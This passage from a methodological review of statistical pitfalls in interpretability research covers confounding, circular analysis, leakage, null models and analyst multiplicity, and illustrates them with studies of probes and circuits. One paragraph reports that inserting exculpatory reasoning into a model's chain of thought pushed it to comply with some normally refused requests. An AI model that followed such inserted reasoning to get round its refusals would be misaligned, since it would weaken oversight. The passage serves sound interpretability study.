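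The advantage on factual questions is modest. In a further analysis that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, it ranged from about zero to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. On the larger of the two mathematics datasets, the difference was between −0.011 and −0.004. The smaller dataset had only 142 to 216 suitable questions for each pair of the original models, too few to rule out a small advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure and is similar for every model.

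Questions on which the models disagree tend to be hard for both, which might affect the probes differently for reasons unrelated to model-specific information. Ashuach and colleagues reply that added difficulty should harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas the peer probes lost more accuracy. But selecting these questions also puts peer probes at a disadvantage, because any information about the peer's own success is misleading when the models disagree. The result is still good evidence of model-specific information, since information that the models share should help both probes about equally. However, a developer cannot use it to estimate accuracy in use, where nobody knows beforehand which questions the models will disagree on.

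### How far a corrected threshold closes the gap

A model's output probabilities can contain information that its final answer does not. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half followed from the premises, and the other half each had one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations, tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

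Before choosing a token, a model computes a score called a logit for each possible one. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. This margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero for every conclusion. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, a value they fitted on other logical structures, increased accuracy to 81.0% and closed about 78% of the gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

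Moving a threshold does not change how a score ranks the conclusions, so the probe kept its AUROC advantage of 0.076 over the margin. In Qwen3-8B, the advantage was only 0.008, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The pattern may not hold for every task. When the 0.6B model had to work out where an ant would be after two or three moves on a grid, the probe's AUROC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. All the tasks were synthetic, and the threshold needs refitting when the prompt's wording changes.

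Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. In a 4B model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, against 0.818 for a probe on the activations. Most wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise from the text. A claim that a model has hidden knowledge therefore needs a baseline that includes the answer's visible features and, where available, the output probabilities with a corrected threshold.

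### Residual confounding

Researchers can misexplain a real gain over a baseline. They often add a measure of task difficulty to a regression and conclude that any remaining association between the internal metric and failure is unrelated to difficulty. This is correct only if they measured difficulty without error.

The partial correlation between a metric M and failure F after adjusting for a variable Z is

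r_partial = (r_MF − r_MZ × r_FZ) / √((1 − r_MZ²) × (1 − r_FZ²))

Suppose the metric and failure each have a correlation of 0.7 with true difficulty and are otherwise unrelated. Their raw correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and adjusting for true difficulty reduces it to zero. If the available measure of difficulty has a reliability of 0.6, its correlation with both the metric and failure is 0.7 × √0.6, or about 0.542. Adjusting for this measure leaves a partial correlation of (0.49 − 0.294) / (1 − 0.294), or about 0.28, although the metric contains no information about failure beyond difficulty.

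| Reliability of the difficulty measure | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

This false remainder is called residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature removed the correlation, but adjusting for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a spurious association remained after adjusting for the ratings 92% of the time.

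A larger sample makes the error more likely, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. In the difficulty example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.33 with 1,000 prompts and from 0.26 to 0.30 with 10,000. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a much weaker confounder (correlations of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.8), 16% of studies with 3,000 observations would report a false effect, instead of the intended 5%. With reliabilities of 0.4, 48% would.

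Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate relationships between the underlying properties instead of the noisy measurements. With several measures of difficulty, such a model can estimate their reliability from the data. With only one measure, researchers can repeat the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. In the example above, the partial correlation would be 0.19 with an assumed reliability of 0.8, but zero with the true value of 0.6. A researcher who can't rule out 0.6 has no good evidence that the metric measures anything beyond difficulty. This approach also needs more data. Suppose the metric and difficulty overlap heavily and the true partial correlation is 0.2. To detect it in 80% of studies, researchers need about 200 observations if they measure difficulty perfectly, 400 if the reliability is 0.8 and 2,300 if it is 0.4.

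The gain can still help with forecasting, because a second noisy measure of difficulty improves on the first alone.

### Over-adjustment

Adjusting for too many variables can also mislead, because some may be mediators, which are variables on the causal path between two others. Suppose that misreading a question changes a model's activations and also makes its answer longer, and that longer answers contain more errors. Answer length is then a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the misreading's effect on failure. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* describes the same problem in medicine, where some studies of obesity and mortality adjusted for diabetes, even though obesity causes diabetes and diabetes raises the risk of death. It cites a review by Flegal and colleagues, who judged 34 of 97 such studies "possibly over-adjusted".

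*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a variable on the causal path can enlarge or reverse an estimated effect, although many researchers expect it only to shrink the effect. In the paper's simulation, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education also reduced smoking, which is a cause of breast cancer. Adjusting for smoking removed this protective path and increased the estimate to 13 points. Something similar could happen if a misreading directly raised a model's failure rate by 15 points but also led the model to check its work more, which lowered the rate by 10. The total effect would be 5 points, but adjusting for the amount of checking would give an estimate of 15.

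Whether to adjust for a variable such as answer length depends on the claim. A developer who already records length and wants to know what the internal metric adds should include length in the baseline. A researcher who wants to estimate the total effect of an internal event on failure should leave it out. Task difficulty is safer to adjust for in either case because it is fixed before the run begins.

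Another error comes from adjusting for a collider, a variable that two others both affect, or from selecting data by it. Either can create an association between two variables that have none. Suppose a metric is high in half of a model's 1,000 runs, and the model fails in 20% of runs whether the metric is high or low. The developer reviews only the runs that have a high metric or that fail. These include all 500 runs with a high metric, of which 100 failed, but only the 100 failures from the runs with a low metric. Among reviewed runs, the failure rate is therefore 20% when the metric is high and 100% when it is low, so a useless metric appears to identify safe runs. Analysing all the runs, or a random sample of them, avoids the problem.

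## When a metric is built from the data that tests it

Researchers can make a useless metric look predictive by choosing it with the same outcomes they later use to test it. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives an example from neuroscience. A treatment leaves the average activity of a group of neurons unchanged, so the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones have become more active. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance when first measured, and their activity would have risen without the treatment. A developer would make the same mistake by picking the 20 prompts on which a model failed most often, changing the model, and counting any drop in failures on those prompts as an improvement.

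### Selected correlations in brain imaging

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). The most heated dispute about it began with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, by Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009). They examined studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The studies reported correlations as high as 0.96 between this signal and people's scores on tests of personality or emotion. Measurement error should make correlations that high very rare. If a personality test has a reliability of 0.8 and a voxel's signal has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect relationship between the two would produce an observed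 correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

To find out where the higher figures came from, Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. They received answers for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel's activity with the test scores, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. These analyses produced the vast majority of the implausibly high correlations.

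Vul and colleagues also ran the procedure on random numbers. Each of 1,000 simulated experiments had 10 people and 10,000 voxels with no true relationship to the test score. The average signal of the voxels that passed p < 0.01 still correlated very strongly with the score. The scatterplots looked convincing too, so a convincing scatterplot is no evidence against circularity.

### The best of 10,000 useless features

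The same thing can happen with a language model's activations. Suppose researchers have failure rates for 100 prompts and 10,000 features that are unrelated to them. Each feature's correlation with the failure rates varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(100 − 1), or about 0.1. The largest of 10,000 independent correlations, ignoring sign, is on average about four standard deviations from zero, so the best feature should have a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. If researchers had tested only one feature, a correlation of 0.4 over 100 prompts would have a p-value of about 0.00004. Multiplying by the 10,000 features tested (the Bonferroni correction) gives a corrected p-value of about 0.4.

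The table shows the largest correlation we would expect by chance in other cases.

| Unrelated features | 20 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 348,160 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Real activations are correlated, so 10,000 of them provide fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a high value. This lowers the expected maximum, but not by much. If they were equivalent to only 1,000 independent features, the expected maximum over 100 prompts would still be 0.34. Adding prompts reduces it much faster.

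Combining the selected features makes the problem worse. About 50 of the 10,000 features would have a positive correlation with p < 0.01, and these correlations would average about 0.29. Each of the 50 matches the failure rates slightly by chance, and the rest of its variation is noise that differs from feature to feature. Averaging the features cancels most of the noise and keeps the match. We calculate that the average would correlate at about 0.9 with the failure rates, although none of the features contains information about failure.

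### What the critics of Vul and colleagues accepted

*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009) replied by rejecting the charge that these studies were invalid. It argued that searching the whole brain is a single, legitimate test of which regions correlate with a trait, and that the correlation reported afterwards merely describes the result. It accepted that selection biases such correlations upward, but estimated from the survey's data that the bias was only about 0.12. Lieberman told Lehrer in an interview, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, that the aim was to locate effects, not to measure their size.

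The estimate of 0.12 comes from comparing selected correlations with those from independent analyses. Vul and colleagues had already warned against using the independent ones as a guide to the true correlations, because journals mostly publish significant results, and with small samples only large correlations are significant. They also argued that nearly all readers interpret a correlation as a measure of a relationship's strength.

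Other critics disputed the diagnosis. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) treated the problem as mainly the familiar one of multiple testing. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, for example, only correlations of at least 0.68 are significant, so if the true correlation is 0.4, every significant result will overestimate it.

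The two sides were partly defending different claims. With a proper correction for multiple tests, a search can show that some association exists, even though it overestimates the size. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know where to look next, but a developer who wants to use a metric to stop bad runs needs an accurate estimate of the size.

### Choosing the layer or threshold on test data

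*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes circular analysis as one of the statistical problems in early brain imaging and argues that interpretability now faces similar problems. Researchers commonly keep the best-scoring layer, which becomes circular when they report that same score as their result.

Miglani and colleagues, who studied diffusion language models, tested each probe on problems absent from its training data, but state that they had no separate holdout for choosing the layer. We calculate that in their smallest comparison, the best of 30 uninformative layers would average an AUROC of about 0.65 if the layers were independent, and less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. They reported a much higher AUROC of 0.842, so choosing the best layer is unlikely to have created the signal.

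Claims about which layer matters are weaker. Miglani and colleagues reconstructed the AUROC-by-layer curves for six models. The peak moved to a different layer in five of them, but the range of peak values hardly changed (0.67 to 0.81 originally, about 0.68 to 0.82 in the reconstruction). This would happen if several layers were about equally informative.

Choosing a threshold on the test data usually has a smaller effect. If a score ranks 50 failures and 50 successes at random, the best-looking threshold will still classify about 56% of them correctly.

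Selection can also create false differences between groups. In a jealousy study that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another region, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could produce a similar contrast. Someone who picks the best layer for one model and then tests a second model at that layer may likewise conclude that only the first model represents its own errors.

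### The replication of hallucination neurons

Testing a metric on new data guards against overestimating how well it predicts, but does not confirm that the selected neurons are special. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-neurons, could be used to detect hallucinations and also influenced them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then used a form of logistic regression that sets most coefficients to zero, which selected between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons in each analysis.

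The detection result held up. On held-out questions, the selected neurons in Gemma had an AUROC of 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for general trivia and 0.628 for questions from web searches. MedGemma's figures were slightly lower. All of these figures probably overstate how well the neurons would work in ordinary use, because the test excluded borderline questions, which the model answers correctly only some of the time.

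The choice of neurons was much less stable. Across resampled training sets, the average Jaccard index between selections ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method left out. When neurons are this correlated, small changes in the data can determine which ones the method keeps. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, yet the predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are useful for detecting hallucination but do not pinpoint where the model represents it.

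They also report that the neurons affect behaviour. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with hallucination. The significance test compared the selected neurons with no intervention. We would need a direct comparison with the random neurons to know whether the remaining percentage point is real.

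### Leakage through splits and checkpoints

Leakage occurs when a predictor receives information during training or testing that it would not have in use. A common cause is splitting runs at random between training and test sets when several runs share a problem. With ten runs per problem and a fifth of all runs held out, about eight runs of each problem end up in the training set. A probe can then learn to recognise the problem and predict failure from how often the model failed on it in training.

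On the SWE-agent runs, the difficulty oracle of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but a predictor that used the task's text and software repository had only 0.598 on tasks absent from its training data. If the runs were split at random, a predictor could close much of this gap without learning anything that helps on a new task.

Leakage can also come from where in a run researchers take a measurement. Suppose successful runs last 20 turns and failed runs last 40. A predictor that uses the first quarter of each run gets 5 turns from a success and 10 from a failure, so it can separate them perfectly by counting turns. Nobody could use this predictor on a live run, because the length of a quarter is unknown until the run ends.

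One published predictor did better with a 25% cutoff than with a cutoff at a fixed turn, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to this leak. Replacing the 25% cutoff with a fixed number of tokens also lowered the predictor's AUROC from 0.630 to 0.571, and the final length of the run alone had an AUROC of 0.614. The researchers avoided a related leak in their own probes by excluding runs above a token limit, because truncating those runs would have made the amount of text read depend on the final length. Their results for one of the two models therefore apply only to shorter runs.

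### Metrics and outcomes from the same source

Sometimes the same judge, human or automated, labels both the examples that define a metric and the outcomes that test it. The judge's mistakes then inflate the metric's measured accuracy. Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions whether or not its answer hedges, and half its answers hedge. The judge marks every real failure as a failure, but also 30% of the correct answers that hedge. A metric that detects only hedging would have an AUROC of about 0.64 against the judge's labels and 0.5 against the truth. Testing it on new questions would not reveal the error if the same judge labelled the answers.

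The hallucination-neuron replication could have this problem. Its automatic judge counted refusals as incorrect, so a question the model refused ten times was labelled a hallucination. A neuron that responds when the model is about to refuse could therefore help predict "hallucinations" in both the training and test data.

A metric can also be computed from the outcome itself. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) plots how much accuracy each model lost as a disturbance grew. The metric was the curve's initial slope, and the outcome was its highest point. The two had a correlation of 0.72 (p = 0.0003) across 21 combinations of model and dataset. Kumar and Mishra caution that this correlation is "partly a re-description", since both numbers come from one curve.

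When a metric is built from the data that tests it, some correlation is almost guaranteed. If a curve rises in three unrelated steps of equal variance, the first step correlates with the final height at 1/√3, or about 0.58, because the final height includes that step. Kumar and Mishra partly addressed this by recalculating the slope without the largest disturbance. On held-out models, adding the original slope to another predictor reduced the average error from 0.29 to 0.20. Adding the recalculated slope, in cases with enough data, reduced it only from 0.29 to 0.26. Even this smaller improvement may be overstated, because the highest point still includes the early rise.

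*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a broader kind of circularity, in which researchers present something already known as a discovery because they never compare it with a model built from existing knowledge. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade. An example in interpretability would be a "risk direction" that turns out to track answer length.

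### Remedies and their limits

The test data must not share the source of a chance correlation with the data used to build the metric. Vul and colleagues suggested choosing voxels with half of each person's scanner runs and measuring the correlation in the other half. This stops noise that differs between runs from inflating the correlation, but both halves contain the same people. For a language model, the equivalent is to choose a feature using five attempts at each of 100 prompts and test it on five more attempts at the same prompts. A feature measured before the answer begins has the same value both times, and each prompt's failure rate will be similar, so most of a chance correlation of 0.4 could survive unless the test uses new prompts.

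Grouped cross-validation meets this requirement by keeping all the runs of a problem on the same side of each split. Researchers can still pick the best layer afterwards, as the diffusion-model study shows. Similar problems, such as two bugs in the same software repository, can also end up on opposite sides, and grouping by repository is safer in that case.

Nested cross-validation keeps the test data out of the choice of layer. Within each training set, researchers run a second round of cross-validation to choose the layer, token position and other settings, then apply that choice once to the outer test set. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues set the strength of the penalty on their probes' coefficients this way. They did not need to select a layer, because they tested every combination of layer and turn and corrected for the number of tests. A nested score evaluates the selection procedure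 rather than one fixed metric, since each outer split may lead to a different layer. It also does not account for decisions researchers make outside the procedure, such as dropping a dataset after a disappointing result.

A locked test set covers those decisions too, if researchers fix the metric and the threshold before looking at it and use it only once. If they return to it after each revision, it gradually becomes part of the data used for selection. A small locked set gives an imprecise estimate, and one from the same source as the training data will contain the same labelling errors.

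Independently produced labels address that last problem. Researchers can define a direction with one judge's labels and test it against a different judge's labels or the results of program tests. Lu and colleagues avoided the most direct form of circularity by building the Assistant Axis from role-play responses instead of harmful-response rates. Separate judges may still share a bias. For example, two language models might both mistake confident answers for correct ones. Independent labels also don't correct for choosing the best of many features.

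Selective inference tests a feature on the same data used to select it and adjusts the p-value for the selection. Suppose researchers examine a feature only if its correlation with failure has a one-sided p-value below 0.005. One selected feature has a correlation of 0.30 over 100 prompts, for an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.0012. If the feature is really unrelated to failure, the probability of a correlation this high, given that the feature passed the filter, is 0.0012 / 0.005 = 0.24, which is unremarkable. This calculation requires an exact selection rule, which researchers rarely have if they tried several prompts or datasets informally. Selective inference also often produces wide confidence intervals, and it can't correct for leakage or biased labels.

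## Null comparisons and the effect of analysts' choices

A score computed on new data still needs something to compare it with. Papers usually compare an AUROC or an accuracy with 0.5 and a correlation with zero, but in small samples the scores of uninformative measurements vary widely around these values. Ferrara (*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, 2026) trained probes to detect whether someone had altered a model's activations and tested each on 48 held-out examples. When Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times, about one retrained probe in 20 reached at least 62.5% accuracy. The real probes reached 95.8% in one model and 75.0% in another, and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched them.

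More data narrows the range of chance results, but a metric can also be genuinely associated with the outcome for reasons unrelated to the claim. To check for this, researchers apply the same analysis to a null model, a comparison system or score known to lack the property of interest. If the null model scores as highly as the real one, the score is not evidence for the property.

### The dead salmon

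In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photographs and periods of rest. At p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. That many tests would normally produce about eight false positives, which tend to occur in clusters because neighbouring voxels share noise. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a threshold of 0.25.

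In a journal article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues report that 67 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use such a correction. Many researchers relied instead on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size. The article cites a simulation in which one such rule (p < 0.005 and at least 10 adjacent voxels) produced significant clusters in almost every dataset of pure noise.

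Correcting for thousands of tests also hides real effects that are too weak to pass the corrected threshold. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, therefore recommend showing results below the threshold in fainter colours in brain images instead of leaving them out. For a probe, the equivalent is to plot the AUROC at every layer next to the range of null results.

### A language model with random weights

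*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some of the main patterns of variation in these activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

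The correlations are like the salmon's voxels. They are individually weak and come from testing many patterns in many layers, and according to the paper, a correction for multiple tests should remove them. The probe probably succeeds for a different reason. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence still depends on which words it contains. A probe can therefore learn that "wonderful" goes with positive reviews. This association is real and would become clearer with more sentences, so a correction for multiple tests would not remove it. Only a comparison with a randomised network would show that the probe's success does not depend on anything BERT learned in training.

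The paper makes this comparison with 1,000 sentences and 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew toward the later layers, so a more precise test might find a difference. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

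The p-value in these tests is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null models and k is the number that score at least as high as the real one. If none of 100 null models matches the real one, p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

Another experiment in the paper used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than random ones, so training had added geographical structure, but much less than one would infer from comparing the trained model's score with zero.

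### Four failure modes and a reporting procedure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. The examples in the table apply them to internal metrics.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data, seed or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | The best layer changes when researchers resample the prompts |
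| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A linear probe misses a nonlinear relationship |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different sets of neurons predict failures equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | A probe can read a property, and researchers conclude that the model uses it |

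Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network that copies its input (0 or 1) to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone has no effect because the other is sufficient. The explanations "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" therefore fit equally well, however many inputs researchers test. To decide between them, researchers can set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which an explanation that includes only B cannot predict.

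Under the paper's reporting procedure, researchers first state the behaviour and inputs under study, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error. They then report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained and whether other explanations fit equally well. They estimate how far the result varies with seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and compare it with null models. Finally, they say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. Much of this takes little compute, since several of the null comparisons need no retraining and at most one extra pass through the model.

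### What each null tests

| Null | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcomes shuffled among runs of the same task | Does the metric distinguish failures from successes on the same task? |
| Random directions matched to the activations' covariance (how much they vary, separately and together) | Is this direction better than an arbitrary one? |
| Reinitialised weights | Does the result depend on anything the model learned? |
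| Partly trained checkpoints | At what stage of training did the association appear? |

Shuffling outcomes across all tasks is a weaker test than shuffling them within each task, because shuffling across tasks also breaks the link between difficulty and failure. For example, on the two Django tasks of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a score that depended only on the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.90. If we shuffle all 20 outcomes, the AUROC reaches 0.90 only about once in 1,800 shuffles, so the score looks highly significant. If we shuffle only within each task, the AUROC is 0.90 every time, which shows that the score contains no information about individual runs.

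As a kind of question-only baseline, researchers can use activations from a network with random weights to predict a trained model's failures. If they predict those failures as well as the trained model's own activations do, the information probably comes from the wording of the prompt. The random network's own failure rate is of little use because the network fails at almost everything.

### Random directions with high AUROCs

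Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies of well-known people with one year changed. The model had to split each biography into claims and correct any errors. It restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62. Yen wanted to know whether restoring the year involves the same conflict between text and memory that occurs when a model answers questions about a misleading passage. If so, a probe trained only on such questions should distinguish the two groups of claims.

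The probe's AUROC was 0.98 at the last of the 21 layers tested and 0.91 at layer 19. Both are far above the range of 0.41 to 0.59 that scores assigned at random would usually produce for groups of this size. Random directions produced a much wider range. When Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 of them at the last layer, the middle 95% of their AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. The probe's AUROC was above that range at the last layer, but just inside the corresponding range at layer 19.

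Random directions can separate the two groups this well if their activations differ in many ways, or along a few directions with high variance. Almost any direction then picks up part of the difference, and chance determines whether its AUROC is above or below 0.5. Yen did not test this explanation, but probes trained directly on the claims had AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer, so the groups were very easy to separate.

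After correction for the 21 layers, only the last layer was significantly better than random directions. That result held when Yen drew directions with equal variance in every dimension or with the covariance of the probe's training data, but not when the directions had the covariance of the claims' own activations (corrected p = 0.15). Yen also compared the probe with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels, which were too few to produce a significant result. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the strictest threshold for 21 tests is 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, which requires at least 419 shuffles.

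The wide range makes the probe's high AUROC weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It does not show that the activations lack the information, because a random direction with an AUROC of 0.91 does separate these claims.

### When the null or the measurement is faulty

A covariance-matched null can be too demanding when one activation dominates the variance, because the random directions are then almost identical and a real direction has little chance of standing out. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, gives examples from a research programme on how models decide to refuse requests. A single activation accounted for 59% of the total variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and another accounted for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions with the same covariance nearly all point along that activation. The 95th percentile of their cosine similarity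 was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, where no activation dominates.

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each activation by its standard deviation before drawing the random directions. The participation ratio measures the effect:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λs are the variances along the data's principal directions. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and 1 if one direction has all of it. Standardising the data raised the ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen. Yen's study used a model from the same family, so a dominant activation may partly explain why the null matched to the claims was so hard to beat. Standardising can also mislead. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's comparisons, standardising and removing the dominant activations led to opposite conclusions.

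A positive control, a case where the property is known to be present, can show that a measurement doesn't work. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far directions in OLMo-3 lay within a space of moral concepts. At the token just before the model's reply, directions known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score at that token would therefore not show that a direction lacked moral content.

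Another error went undetected because the check had no upper limit. The contributions of OLMo-3's components to a refusal direction should have added up to the measured total, but they added up to 3.05 times as much. The check required only that the sum be at least 0.90 of the total. When the researchers accounted for a normalisation step, the ratio fell to 0.9999, and the check now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

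A push toward compliance can go undetected when a model's refusals are at the ceiling. GPT-OSS-20B refused all seven harmless requests after researchers inserted incriminating reasoning, but it complied with none of seven normally refused requests after they inserted exculpatory reasoning. This suggested that its reasoning could only push it toward refusal. However, the normally refused requests were already at the ceiling, so a modest push toward compliance might not have changed the outcome. Seven requests were also too few to rule out a true compliance rate as high as about 43%. In a later test with a graded series of exculpatory texts, the strongest made the model comply with 6 of 10 such requests.

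Reblitz-Richardson makes four recommendations:

- Place each measurement on a scale that includes both a null and positive controls.
- If an intervention has erratic effects on one outcome, check whether it has a consistent effect on another outcome that it should also change.
- Calculate the smallest detectable effect before running the experiment.
- Report whether a measurement comes from before or after the layer at which the model settles its decision.

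The last recommendation follows from a comparison of Llama and OLMo. When the researchers intervened at layer 16, the two models differed by 1.03 on a measure of whether refusal is easier to trigger than to reverse, but Llama's decision was fixed by that layer. When they intervened at layer 12, the difference was only 0.26. All six failures come from one research programme, and each appeared in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the list contains only failures that someone noticed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many the checks miss.

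### Disagreement among defensible analyses

The null is one of many choices an analyst makes. Psychologists developed specification-curve analysis to show how much such choices matter. Each defensible combination of choices is called a specification. Researchers run them all, sort the results, and plot them above a chart showing which choices produced each result. Readers can then see whether a finding holds generally or depends on one unusual choice.

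*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this method to circuit discovery, whose results are known to vary with the data and settings. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts documenting the same AI system for a regulator would reach the same conclusion. The study used GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. The specifications varied the search method, the way of disabling connections, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording and the random seed, using only options from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications.

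A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where in the network it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was. Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim, and 73.2% of the pairs among them disagreed. The most common claim was a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41.1% of the total), followed by a small circuit mainly in the late layers (28.5%). Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

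The other 8,279 specifications dropped out because no circuit met their threshold. This rule removed 0.3% of the specifications that used one metric, comprehensiveness, but between 63% and 78% of those that used the other three. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% figure therefore describes only the remaining specifications, which are not a balanced sample of the original design.

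Circuit size also distorted the comparison with a null. Mahale generated random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network, so all such circuits lead to the same claim. This lowered the share of random pairs that disagreed to 67.7%, which made the real circuits look less consistent than random ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the result reversed, with 27.5% of real pairs disagreeing compared with 42.3% of random pairs. Real circuits therefore contain some consistent information, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were most important when size was held constant and left out of the claim.

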